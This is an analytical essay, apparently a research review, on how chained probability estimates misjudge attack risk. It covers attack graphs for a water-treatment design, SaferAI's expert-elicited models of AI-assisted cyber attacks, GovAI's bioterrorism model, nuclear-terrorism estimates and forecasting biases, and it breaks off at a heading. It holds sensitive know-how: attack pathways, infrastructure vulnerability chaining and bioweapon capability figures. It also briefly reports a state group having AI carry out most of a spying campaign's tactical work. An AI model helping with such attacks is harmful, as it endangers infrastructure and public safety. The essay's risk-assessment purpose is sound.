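Someone who knows only the average can get any of these answers by choosing the gap between high and low skill. Testing the same actors on two steps would help. But in the third row, 53 percent of actors would pass both steps, compared with 49 percent if the steps were independent. A study would need roughly 200 actors to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, more than took part in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Evaluators who can't run such a study have to ask experts to guess the gap.

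If each step in a network has its own separate parents and no arrows connect the steps, success at one step gives no information about the others. The network's estimate for the pathway is then still the product of the marginal step probabilities. In the four-step example, that product is 0.24 however many separate causes the analyst adds to each step. A reader can check that a network avoids this problem by looking for a variable with arrows leading to several steps, or an arrow from one step to the next. This check is worth doing for any network built on expert estimates, including the nonprofit SaferAI's networks for cyber attacks.

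### Attack graphs

Security researchers use similar methods to find routes through a computer network. An *attack graph* shows which machines an intruder could reach from which others, and which vulnerability each move would exploit. Miranda, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs with a Case Study*, built one for a Siemens reference design for water treatment plants. They then proposed a way to estimate how likely an attacker is to reach each device. They multiplied the scores of the vulnerabilities along every path, and combined the paths as if they were independent:

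P(target) = 1 − (1 − P(path 1)) × (1 − P(path 2)) × …

This method treats each path as an AND gate and the set of paths as an OR gate. But all the paths to a device end with the same vulnerability on that device. If that vulnerability has a 4 percent chance of being exploitable, no number of paths can raise the total above 4 percent. For one communications module, the final vulnerability has a score of 0.04, yet Miranda and colleagues report a probability of 0.28 after combining 15 paths. For an energy-management product, the final score is 0.33 and the reported probability is 0.99. These figures could be right only if every path gave the attacker a new, independent chance to exploit the last vulnerability. Otherwise, the probability of exploiting it should be counted once and multiplied by the chance that at least one path reaches it.

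The path products can also be too low. One vulnerability appears at two points in the graph because it affects two devices from the same product family. On a path through both, the formula multiplies by its score twice, although someone who has exploited the first device can probably exploit the second in the same way. With a score of 0.3, the product for the two moves would be 0.09, when the true figure might be close to 0.3.

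The scores come from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a known vulnerability in the wild. That chance depends on how many people try as well as how often they succeed, so it isn't a particular attacker's success rate. A vulnerability that is easy to exploit but of little interest to criminals could have a low score.

The graph is still informative without these probabilities. Miranda and colleagues found that fixing the vulnerability in the outer firewall left no route from outside to the plant's control equipment, and that one misconfigured inner firewall let an intruder reach a zone that should have been isolated. Both findings depend only on which moves are possible, so errors in the scores don't affect them.

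## Expert-built models of AI-assisted attacks

Few attack steps have a record of successes and failures from which to calculate probabilities, so analysts who model AI-assisted attacks mostly ask experts to estimate them. In December 2025 SaferAI published nine Bayesian networks based on such estimates, each for a different type of cyber attack. Each network passes the simple check for shared causes because it has benchmark scores with arrows leading to several steps. But the networks omit what the steps have in common besides the AI's ability.

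### Nine attacks in up to fourteen steps

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI describe an attack by its actor, target and method, and count 560 possible combinations. They kept nine, favouring attacks that have been common and that AI seems likely to help with. They grade attackers on a scale from the research institute RAND, which runs from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the most capable states.

| Attacker | Scenarios |
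|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought passwords; infecting computers to steal passwords for sale |
| OC3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones |
| OC5 | Espionage against government, defence and communications |

The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 *tactics*, or aims, such as getting initial access and moving between machines. Each tactic has many *techniques* for achieving it. A tactic became a step only if failing at it would end the attack. The team also considered drawing an attack tree for one typical network. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives three reasons against this: one network can't represent a whole class of targets, data at that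 level of detail are scarce, and experts might be unable to supply all the estimates.

An intruder may use the same tactic several times in one attack. Experts give a single probability that covers every use. This avoids the error of multiplying separate probabilities as if the uses were independent, when a method that has worked once on a network will probably work there again. But a single probability is harder to estimate, because the expert has to guess how often the tactic will be used and how much easier it gets with repetition.

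Some tactics need breaking down into techniques, which the models combine with three kinds of gate. Here are the results for two techniques that each work 30 percent of the time:

| Gate | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both | 0.09 |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 0.51 |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 0.30 |

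The AND and OR figures assume independence. If success depends on a shared skill, the AND figure is too low and the OR figure is too high, as in any fault tree. The CHOICE figure is correct even if the techniques are related, provided the attacker chooses blindly. An attacker who can tell which technique will work on a given target does better, and with perfect judgment would match the OR gate.

### Turning a benchmark score into a probability

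The models use benchmark scores to measure AI capability. The team looked at more than 20 cyber benchmarks and chose two: Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Each factor that AI might change depends on one of the two. The score is the hardest task the AI can complete, on the assumption that it can also complete every easier one. Experts then estimate each factor for an attacker who has an AI at that level.

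SaferAI had tried this on a single step early in 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy malware against a large company after a successful phishing attack. The experts were told that the chance was 25 percent without AI. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts then estimated the chance if that task were the hardest the AI could solve. Their estimates were 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

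Those ranges come from only five experts. Seven finished the two-hour online workshop, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts had worked in two separate groups, which reached different views. For the fourth task, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 percent, while both experts in the other gave 33 percent. The more worried group thought such a model would make up for many criminals' weak technical skills. The other group thought isolated puzzles were poor evidence about real malware work, which involves many connected problems. Some participants also felt drawn towards higher numbers because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

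This disagreement would matter more over a whole pathway because it isn't specific to malware. Someone who distrusts puzzles as evidence will probably give low estimates at every technical step. Estimates of 60 percent and 33 percent differ by a factor of less than two at one step, but over three such steps they give 22 percent and less than 4 percent, a factor of six.

For the full models, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists. Nine agreed to take part and estimated one scenario, ransomware against small firms. They gave estimates in two rounds, separated by a discussion led by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The scenario has ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so every expert supplied 50 best guesses, each with a range and a level of confidence. To save work, the team didn't ask about steps that succeed at least 85 percent of the time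 without AI. Skipping one such step is reasonable, but if a pathway had three and AI made them all certain, the model would leave out an increase of up to 63 percent in the pathway's chance of success.

The figures for attacks without AI came from sources such as government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. As a test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer can spot a wrong step, but it doesn't test how the steps fit together. A reviewer could find each figure plausible even if the figures came from different populations of attackers and gave a poor estimate when multiplied.

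For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, then asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

### Keeping each expert's answers together

SaferAI combines the estimates by simulation. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run matters because experts who rate attackers' chances highly at one step tend to do so at others. If one expert gives 0.9 for each of four steps and another gives 0.5, the average result is 0.36 with one expert per run, but 0.24 if an expert is picked at random for each step.

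The method preserves disagreement between experts, but it still draws each step separately from a single expert's ranges. An expert who is unsure how useful AI is to attackers in general has the same doubt about every step, and separate draws lose that connection. The pathway estimate is then too low, as it was for the AI model of unknown ability, and looks more certain than it is.

### What the models found

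With the best AI of October 2025, expected yearly damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest proportional rise was in amateur phishing, where the simulated experts cited AI's help with writing personalized emails and researching victims. Expected damage rose further with a hypothetical AI that could complete every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The models did not clearly show that AI would lead ransomware groups to attack larger firms, and results were mixed for attacks on larger infrastructure.

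Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that part of the fall is probably an artefact, because the simulated experts often replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones.

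A simplified example shows how this can lower the average. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. With a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.4 million to $10 million, the mean is $2.4 million. With the same best guess and a narrower range, from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1 million.

The team compared human and simulated experts on the one scenario both had estimated. Their probabilities differed by less than 6 percent on average and never by more than 15 percent. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The increases in total risk based on the human experts' estimates were much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large.

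Such a large gap can arise because the estimates are multiplied together. If seven probabilities are each 6 percent lower, their product falls by about a third. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are each 70 percent lower, their product falls by 97 percent. SaferAI accepts that its simulated estimates may understate total risk, and eight of the nine models depend on them.

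The human answers had problems too. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same estimate for every task linked to one factor, however hard the task was. Experts should give a wider range when their best guess is far from everyone else's, but the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the other guesses varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another.

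### Does the conditioning capture dependence?

SaferAI starts from the chain rule, which is exact. But the experts don't condition each step on all the earlier ones. They condition it on the previous step and on the benchmark score B:

P(step i succeeds | step i − 1 succeeded, B)

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* justifies considering only the previous step by saying that an attack fails if any step fails. That reason isn't sufficient. The shortcut is valid if success at a step implies success at all the earlier ones. This is true in a strict sequence, where an attacker moving between machines inside a network, for example, must already have got in.

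But the tactics don't always form a strict sequence. An attacker can use one several times, or use them in a different order from the formula. For instance, an intruder might learn what is on a network without having gained higher privileges. An estimate based only on the success of the discovery step then leaves out whether the privilege step succeeded, which is also some evidence of the attacker's skill.

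The loss can be large on long pathways. The next table uses the attackers from the network with one skill node. Half of them pass each step 90 percent of the time, and the other half pass each step 50 percent of the time. In this table, attackers can succeed at a step without having passed the earlier ones.

| Steps | Product of averages | Conditioned on the previous step only | Conditioned on all earlier steps |
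|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

An estimate that conditions only on the previous step uses 0.76, the chance of success after one earlier success, for the rest of the pathway. The correct probability keeps rising towards 0.90 with each further success. Even when the steps form a strict sequence, an expert has to estimate each step for the attackers who would get that far rather than for typical attackers.

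SaferAI also argues that conditioning on benchmarks helps to capture correlation between steps. This works when a future model's capability is uncertain, because a shared score makes all the steps easy or hard together. In the published results, however, the score is fixed at either the October 2025 level or the top of the benchmark, so it is the same in every attack and can't explain why some go better than others.

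Targets and attackers still vary once the score is fixed. Some small firms are poorly defended throughout, and some OC3 groups are more competent than others. Skills outside the benchmarks also matter. SaferAI acknowledges that neither benchmark covers social engineering (tricking people into giving access), though its models include attacks that depend on it. A group that is good at deceiving employees might use that skill both to get in and to obtain more passwords.

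The benchmarks can also miss part of the uncertainty about the AI. Each factor depends on only one benchmark, and both benchmarks are root nodes, meaning no arrows lead to them. Unless the analyst links the two scores by hand, the network treats them as unrelated. For example, suppose a strong AI passes each of four steps 90 percent of the time, a weak one passes each 50 percent of the time, and both are equally likely. If all four steps depend on one score, the average pathway success is 0.36. If two steps depend on each benchmark and the scores are unrelated, it is 0.28.

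These omissions mostly make the estimate too low, but one simplification can make it too high. The models treat each step as either a success or a failure, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who leaves none. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that the models omit how such partial failures can make later steps harder. An expert who assumes a clean entry when estimating the later steps will overestimate their probability of success.

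### What SaferAI leaves out, and the alternative of asking directly

SaferAI lists the assumption that steps are independent among its limitations. Its general method can represent dependence with a skill node that has arrows to several steps, or with a *copula*, a formula that joins separate probabilities into a joint distribution with a chosen strength of dependence. Murray and colleagues say they left both out of the cyber models for simplicity. Either would require more estimates from experts who already have 50 to make, and a badly guessed correlation could add its own error. But leaving out correlation amounts to assuming it is zero, which is unlikely to be right when attackers vary in skill.

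Murray and colleagues also describe a shared source of error that would affect all nine models. If the tests fail to draw out an AI's full capabilities, the estimates will be too low at many steps at once. They expect that including this possibility would matter more than any other parameter.

Other simplifications push the results up. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't improve in response. The data are also poor, because attackers rarely publicize their failures and victims often keep quiet. SaferAI therefore advises against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggests using the results for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Comparisons are safer, but dependence between steps can bias them too. In the table above, a ten-step attack is about half as likely to succeed as a four-step one, but conditioning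 only on the previous step makes it look about a fifth as likely.

Experts could instead estimate the yearly damage directly, which would let them allow for effects that the networks omit, such as more criminals taking up an attack once it becomes profitable. Murray and colleagues accept that narrow questions can leave out some routes, but consider such questions easier to answer and useful for showing which steps limit the attacker.

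The choice between the two methods also affects whether disagreement among experts is visible. Experts may agree about every step but disagree about the total because they disagree about how the steps fit together, and a fixed formula hides this. Researchers could check for it with little effort by asking the same nine people how often the whole attack would succeed and comparing their answers with the product of their step estimates. A large gap wouldn't prove the product wrong, since people also misjudge long chains of events, but it would show where to investigate further.

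### GovAI's groups of people

Righetti's bioterrorism model for GovAI accounts for some shared skill by dividing potential attackers into groups. It covers "lone wolf" attacks, in which one to five people deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. Its six estimates are the number of people in each group, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance of being stopped, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

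| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work, without AI | With AI | Would try each year, per million, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The figures with AI are for a hypothetical system that coaches people in the laboratory and helps them plan an attack. GovAI would count the laboratory capability as reached if a randomized trial found that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make influenza viruses. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of this, since its results are consistent with effects ranging from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better.

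Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates.

| | GovAI, without AI | GovAI, with AI | Reviewers' median, without AI | Reviewers' median, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The uncertainty is far larger than the gap between Righetti's estimates and the reviewers'. His 90 percent range for the chance of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI, and 0.15 to 13 percent with it. The reviewers had seen his analysis, so their similar figures are weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. If AI could also help people find new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises to 50,000 a year.

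Treating the groups separately changes the result substantially. Multiplying the table's figures within each group and adding the products gives 0.017 attempts a year by capable people without AI and 0.19 with it, before allowing for those who are stopped. Pooling all 220 million people and multiplying the averages gives 0.005 and 0.10. The pooled figure without AI is too low by a factor of three because multiplying averages doesn't account for the most capable group also being the most likely to try. Pooling also exaggerates the effect of AI, giving a 20-fold rise instead of an 11-fold one.

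GovAI avoids another error by assigning one probability to the laboratory work as a whole, instead of multiplying probabilities for stages that share hands-on skills. A trial can also measure that single probability directly, which isn't possible for most of SaferAI's steps.

The model still leaves out some dependence between steps. Within a group, people who are better at the laboratory work may also be better at avoiding detection. The model also gives every attack the same 20 percent chance of becoming an epidemic, whoever carries it out. PhDs make about half of the capable attempts without AI but only a tenth with it. If attacks by the less experienced people who make most of the added attempts are less likely to cause an epidemic, the model overstates the effect of AI.

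GovAI identifies three "hard steps": finding a suitable virus, getting materials and working undetected, and doing the laboratory work. It rates the second step as moderately difficult and the other two as hard. Experts told Righetti that no single step blocks every attempt, and many compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. On this view, removing several barriers at once can multiply the risk.

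How much removing one barrier raises the overall success rate depends on whether the barriers stop the same people. If two barriers each stop 90 percent of people independently, 1 percent pass both, and removing one barrier raises this to 10 percent. If both stop the same people, 10 percent already pass, and removing one changes nothing. An analyst who assumes independence could therefore greatly overstate how much AI raises the success rate by removing a single barrier.

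### From models to thresholds

SaferAI and GovAI estimate risk, but developers also have to decide how much risk to accept. In a January 2026 report, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) propose Bayesian networks as a basis for risk thresholds, which they want to be quantitative so that developers can tell when a model is getting close to one. A network could combine benchmarks, experts' attempts to misuse a model and evidence about real attacks, and analysts could update it as new results came in. The report applies the idea to phishing but doesn't propose a single definitive threshold.

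A network model of phishing would need at least one shared cause. AI can write more convincing messages and tailor them to each victim, and both abilities depend on its command of language.

The dependence between steps may be even stronger when AI, rather than a person, carries out the attack. A human team can give each step to a different specialist, but a single AI has the same strengths and weaknesses at nearly every step. Jackson and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI perform 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

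In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed harmonized thresholds that express danger as added expected harm, so the thresholds depend directly on estimates of this kind. The attacker tiers in their biological model, like GovAI's groups, account for some of the skill shared across stages. Their cyber model has no such adjustment and, as they acknowledge, neglects correlation between stages.

Fully conditional probabilities would already include that correlation, so the cyber figures are better read as separate estimates for each stage. Their product is likely to be too low, so a model could stay below a harm threshold that it should have crossed. In the ten-step example with two types of attacker, the product of averages is too low by a factor of six.

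The table compares the approaches by how they treat dependence and by the likely error in their estimates of success, excluding mistakes in the experts' individual figures.

| Model | Dependence it includes | Dependence it leaves out | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's cyber models | The previous step, the AI's benchmark score, and each expert's general optimism or pessimism | Target difficulty, differences between attackers at one level, and links between one expert's doubts | Too low overall; too high where alternative techniques share a skill or early mistakes harm later steps |
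| SaferAI's early-2025 mapping study | Success at the earlier phishing step | Links to later steps, which it doesn't estimate | None from combining steps, because it covers only one |
| GovAI's bioterrorism model | Differences between three skill groups | Differences within groups, and the effect of skill on whether an attack becomes an epidemic | Somewhat too low without AI; the increase from AI may be too high |
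| The network approach of Jackson and colleagues | Whatever shared causes the analyst adds | Any shared cause without a node or arrow | Depends on the network; too low if steps that must all succeed have only separate causes |
| Harmonized thresholds, biology | Differences between attacker tiers, and success at earlier steps | Differences within tiers, if experts picture a typical attacker | Somewhat too low |
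| Harmonized thresholds, cyber | Little, since all tiers share the same step probabilities | Correlation between stages | Too low, possibly by a large factor on long pathways |

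## Earlier multiplied estimates and how people judge chains of events

Before anyone modelled AI-assisted attacks, analysts had estimated the risk of nuclear and biological terrorism by multiplying the probabilities of the steps involved. Two such estimates of the risk that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb differ by at least a factor of tens of thousands.

### Twenty barriers or three

The political scientist John Mueller counted about twenty barriers that a terrorist group would have to clear. An attempt succeeds about once in a million if the chance of clearing each barrier is one half (0.5²⁰), and about once in 3.5 billion if it is one third.

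In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) multiplied the probabilities of only three steps: getting a weapon or the material for one, turning it into a working bomb, and delivering and detonating it. He considered four routes for the first step.

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Theft with an insider's help | 0.3 | 0.3 |
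| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 0.20 chance of getting the material. Bunn put the other two steps at 0.4 and 0.7, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056. He offered these figures as one plausible example and invited readers to substitute their own.

Bunn's steps are on average slightly harder than Mueller's. Three equal steps with the same product as Bunn's would each have a probability of 0.38, which is below one half. The gap between their estimates comes from the number of steps. Another analyst, Michael Levi, tried ten obstacles with an 80 percent chance at each.

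| Estimate | Steps | Chance at each step | One attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller, one third | 20 | 0.33 | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| Mueller, one half | 20 | 0.5 | 1 in 1 million |
| Bunn | 3 | 0.38 on average | 1 in 18 |
| Levi | 10 | 0.8 | 1 in 9 |

Mueller's twenty barriers would give Bunn's answer if the probability of overcoming each were 0.87. Assigning one half to each of several barriers within the task of getting the material implies a much lower chance of success than assigning one half to the whole task, even though one half may seem a neutral guess for any barrier that nobody has measured.

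The assumption of independence matters more with twenty steps than with three. If one group in 100 cleared each barrier 90 percent of the time and the rest cleared it slightly less than half the time, the average at each barrier would still be 0.5. But a randomly chosen group would clear all twenty about once in 820 attempts, over a thousand times as often as the product of the averages implies. Bunn's formula lets the probabilities differ between groups, though his example uses the same probabilities for every group.

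Attackers also choose their routes and targets, and a single list of barriers leaves out alternative routes. Bunn included several routes but divided the groups among them in fixed proportions. If every group took the most promising route, theft with an insider's help, the chance of success per attempt would rise from 0.056 to 0.084. Bunn also expected thieves to seek out the most weakly guarded sites, which would raise their success rate above the average for all sites.

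### Attempts, years and decades

Bunn assumed two capable groups, each with a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, or six attempts per decade on average. This gives a risk of 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years. Six attempts would raise Mueller's estimate of one in a million only to six in a million, so the number of attempts explains little of the gap between the two estimates.

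Bunn's own review of the evidence suggests that six attempts per decade may be too many. He counted three to six known attempts over the previous fifteen years, which would imply two to four per decade and a ten-year risk of 11 to 21 percent. He chose a higher rate to allow for undetected attempts.

Part of the disagreement in this field comes from mixing up units. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) found that estimates of the annual probability differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from Mueller's one in three billion to the political scientist Graham Allison's more than one in two. But Mueller's product is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and Bunn lists Allison's estimate among forecasts for a decade. A probability of one half over ten years is about 7 percent a year.

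Bunn seems to have made a similar mistake. He considered a counterterrorism policy that removes a fifth of the groups and makes the others 40 percent less likely to succeed, and calculated that the ten-year risk would fall from 29 to 9.4 percent. But he applied the 40 percent reduction to the yearly risk, 0.034, when he should have applied it to the success rate per attempt, 0.056. With 0.056, the ten-year risk falls to 15 percent, so the policy cuts the risk by about half rather than two-thirds.

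The inputs have little evidence behind them. As Downes and Hobbs point out, Bunn's figures for the black market rest on two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which obtained any nuclear material. Bunn acknowledged that the 20 percent chance of success might be too high. When he halved the chances of getting the material and of building the bomb, the ten-year risk fell from 29 to 8 percent. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called his calculation plausible but would have put the risk ten times lower because the material is so hard to get.

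Downes and Hobbs conclude that no number for this risk is meaningful, and that models are useful mainly for showing where analysts disagree. But governments still have to decide how much to spend on prevention. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) quotes the researcher Edieal Pinker, who called weighing the costs and benefits of defence "a meaningless exercise" without an estimate of how likely an attack is. A rough range can be enough for some of these decisions. Bunn used a figure of $4 trillion per attack and argued that even a 1 percent risk over ten years would mean an expected loss of $40 billion.

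### When the attacker's choices are inputs

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) multiplied probabilities on a larger scale in its first bioterrorism risk assessment. The assessment used a long *event tree*, a diagram that starts with an initial event, such as a group's decision to attack, and branches into the events that could follow. Each branch has a probability conditional on the branches before it, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that scenario.

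The department asked the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body unrelated to the nuclear regulator, for an outside review. The resulting report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found needlessly complicated probability models, far more detail than the data could support, and mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results. Correcting these faults would not have fixed a more basic problem with how the department's assessment represented terrorists' behaviour.

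An event tree suits a machine because strengthening a pump doesn't make a valve fail more often, but an attacker can respond to a new defence by trying something else. Downes and Hobbs quote the council's conclusion that the probabilities of adversaries' choices "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". To say how likely a group is to choose a given route, an expert must already have worked out the group's whole strategy, which the model is supposed to reveal.

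This can make a defence look much better than it is. Suppose route A works 30 percent of the time, route B works 20 percent of the time, and experts expect 70 percent of attackers to choose A. The overall success rate is 27 percent. A new defence then cuts success on route A to 5 percent.

| How attackers respond | Success rate after the new defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| They choose as before | 9.5% | 65% |
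| They all switch to route B | 20% | 26% |

Downes and Hobbs give a real example. Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but terrorist groups turned to other attacks, including hostage-taking and assassination, which killed as many civilians in the end.

To make the attackers' choice an output of the model, an analyst gives them a goal and has the model find the best route against each defence. But nobody knows exactly what the attackers want or how well informed they are. Bunn notes that terrorists may not know which sites hold usable material or how well those sites are guarded. A model in which attackers always find the best route can therefore overstate their success, and a model with fixed choices can understate it. Running both would at least show how much the estimate depends on the attackers' ability to adapt.

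DHS received a draft of the council's report in January 2008 and wrote a detailed technical response (Department of Homeland Security, 2008). After the final report came out that September, DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt all "credible, substantiated" recommendations in later editions, which left the department to decide which ones qualified.

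Nine years later, Downes and Hobbs found that models of nuclear terrorism still didn't represent how terrorists and governments respond to each other, with one exception, a model of nuclear smuggling. Recent models of AI-assisted attacks, including those from GovAI and SaferAI, also take the number of attempts from expert estimates.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of enough stages, even at one half each, makes almost any event look impossible. Some writers see this as a flaw in the method itself, which they call the *multiple-stage fallacy*. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article, explains that an analyst can get a tiny probability this way even for events that happened.

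The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver described six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. With two stages left at 50 percent each, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent. Trump won the nomination.

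The early forecast could have been wrong even if 50 percent was a fair estimate for each stage on its own. For example, suppose there was a one in five chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass each stage 90 percent of the time, and otherwise he was a weak one, who would pass each stage 40 percent of the time. The average chance of passing each stage would then be 50 percent.

| | Multiplying 50 percent | Strong-or-weak model |
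|---|---|---|
| Passes all six stages | 1.6% | 11% |
| Passes the last two, after passing four | 25% | 72% |

Four successes would be strong evidence that he was the strong kind of candidate, so the later forecast is close to the market's. It was still reasonable in August 2015 to think he would probably lose. The wiki article accepts this too, and objects mainly to giving someone who had passed four stages only a 50 percent chance at each of the other two.

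Defenders of multiplication reply that the chain rule is exact, so Silver's mistake must have been in his conditional probabilities. They are right, but such probabilities are hard to estimate because the analyst has to imagine having already been surprised several times and work out what else would then have to be true.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whom the article quotes, goes further and calls the method "doomed". He argues that people avoid probabilities close to 1 because they worry about being overconfident, and that the resulting errors compound over a long pathway. If ten steps each have a true conditional probability of 0.95 but a cautious expert says 0.85, the product is 0.20 instead of 0.60. At a very hard step, though, avoiding extreme probabilities makes the estimate too high. If two steps each have a true probability of 0.05 and the expert says 0.15, the product is nine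 times too high. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies best to long pathways of fairly easy steps, and much less to those with a severe bottleneck.

Silver's forecast is also weak evidence that multiplied estimates are usually too low. Critics cite it because it failed. Sixteen other major candidates sought the same nomination and lost, and nobody would remember a six-stage argument that gave one of them a 2 percent chance. A fair test would collect many multiplied forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, then count how many of the events happened.

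### When people judge the whole directly

Estimating the whole pathway directly, instead of multiplying, is also biased. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from bags. One bet paid if a single draw from a bag that was half red came up red. Another paid if seven draws in a row came up red from a bag that was 90 percent red, with the marble returned each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, against 50 percent for the single draw. When the bet required only one success in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, people made the opposite mistake and preferred the single draw, although the seven draws gave a 52 percent chance.

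Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that people start from the probability of a single draw, such as 90 percent, and don't adjust it enough for the number of draws. Anyone who judged an attack this way would overestimate the chance that every step in a sequence succeeds and underestimate the chance that at least one of several alternative routes succeeds.

Experienced forecasters can make a related mistake. In a study Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, though the two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. The invasion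 supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the combination easier to believe.

These results are compatible with the charge that multiplied estimates are too low, because the two errors come from different tasks. People in the experiments judged a whole sequence directly, while Silver estimated each stage and multiplied the results. But the experiments weaken one common argument against multiplication, that the product feels too small, because even a correct product would often feel too small.

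The marble bets also differ from attacks in that participants knew the exact probability of each draw, and the draws were independent. When the steps of an attack are correlated, someone who expects more success than the product of the step probabilities may be right. The bets also show only the direction of the error, because preferring a 48 percent chance to a 50 percent one doesn't reveal how likely people thought the seven draws were.

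Splitting an event into parts also changes how likely people think it is. In a 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated a 58 percent chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73 percent. The true figure was about 92 percent, so listing the causes separately made the estimate more accurate in this case.

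People can also fail to notice what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people should have moved the probability of the missing causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. An expert reviewing an attack diagram could easily overlook a missing route in the same way.

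Both studies split an event into alternatives, so they don't test the effect of splitting a sequence into more stages. Still, the form of a diagram can push an estimate either way. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a long list of alternatives makes an event look likely. If twenty independent routes each have a 5 percent chance of working, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one works. If the true figure is 2 percent per route, that chance falls to 33 percent.

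Researchers could test for both effects by giving one group of experts a pathway in five stages and another group the same pathway in ten, then comparing the products of their estimates. Good conditional estimates would yield roughly the same product in both groups, because the probability of each stage would rise as the stages got smaller.

### What twenty quiet years can show

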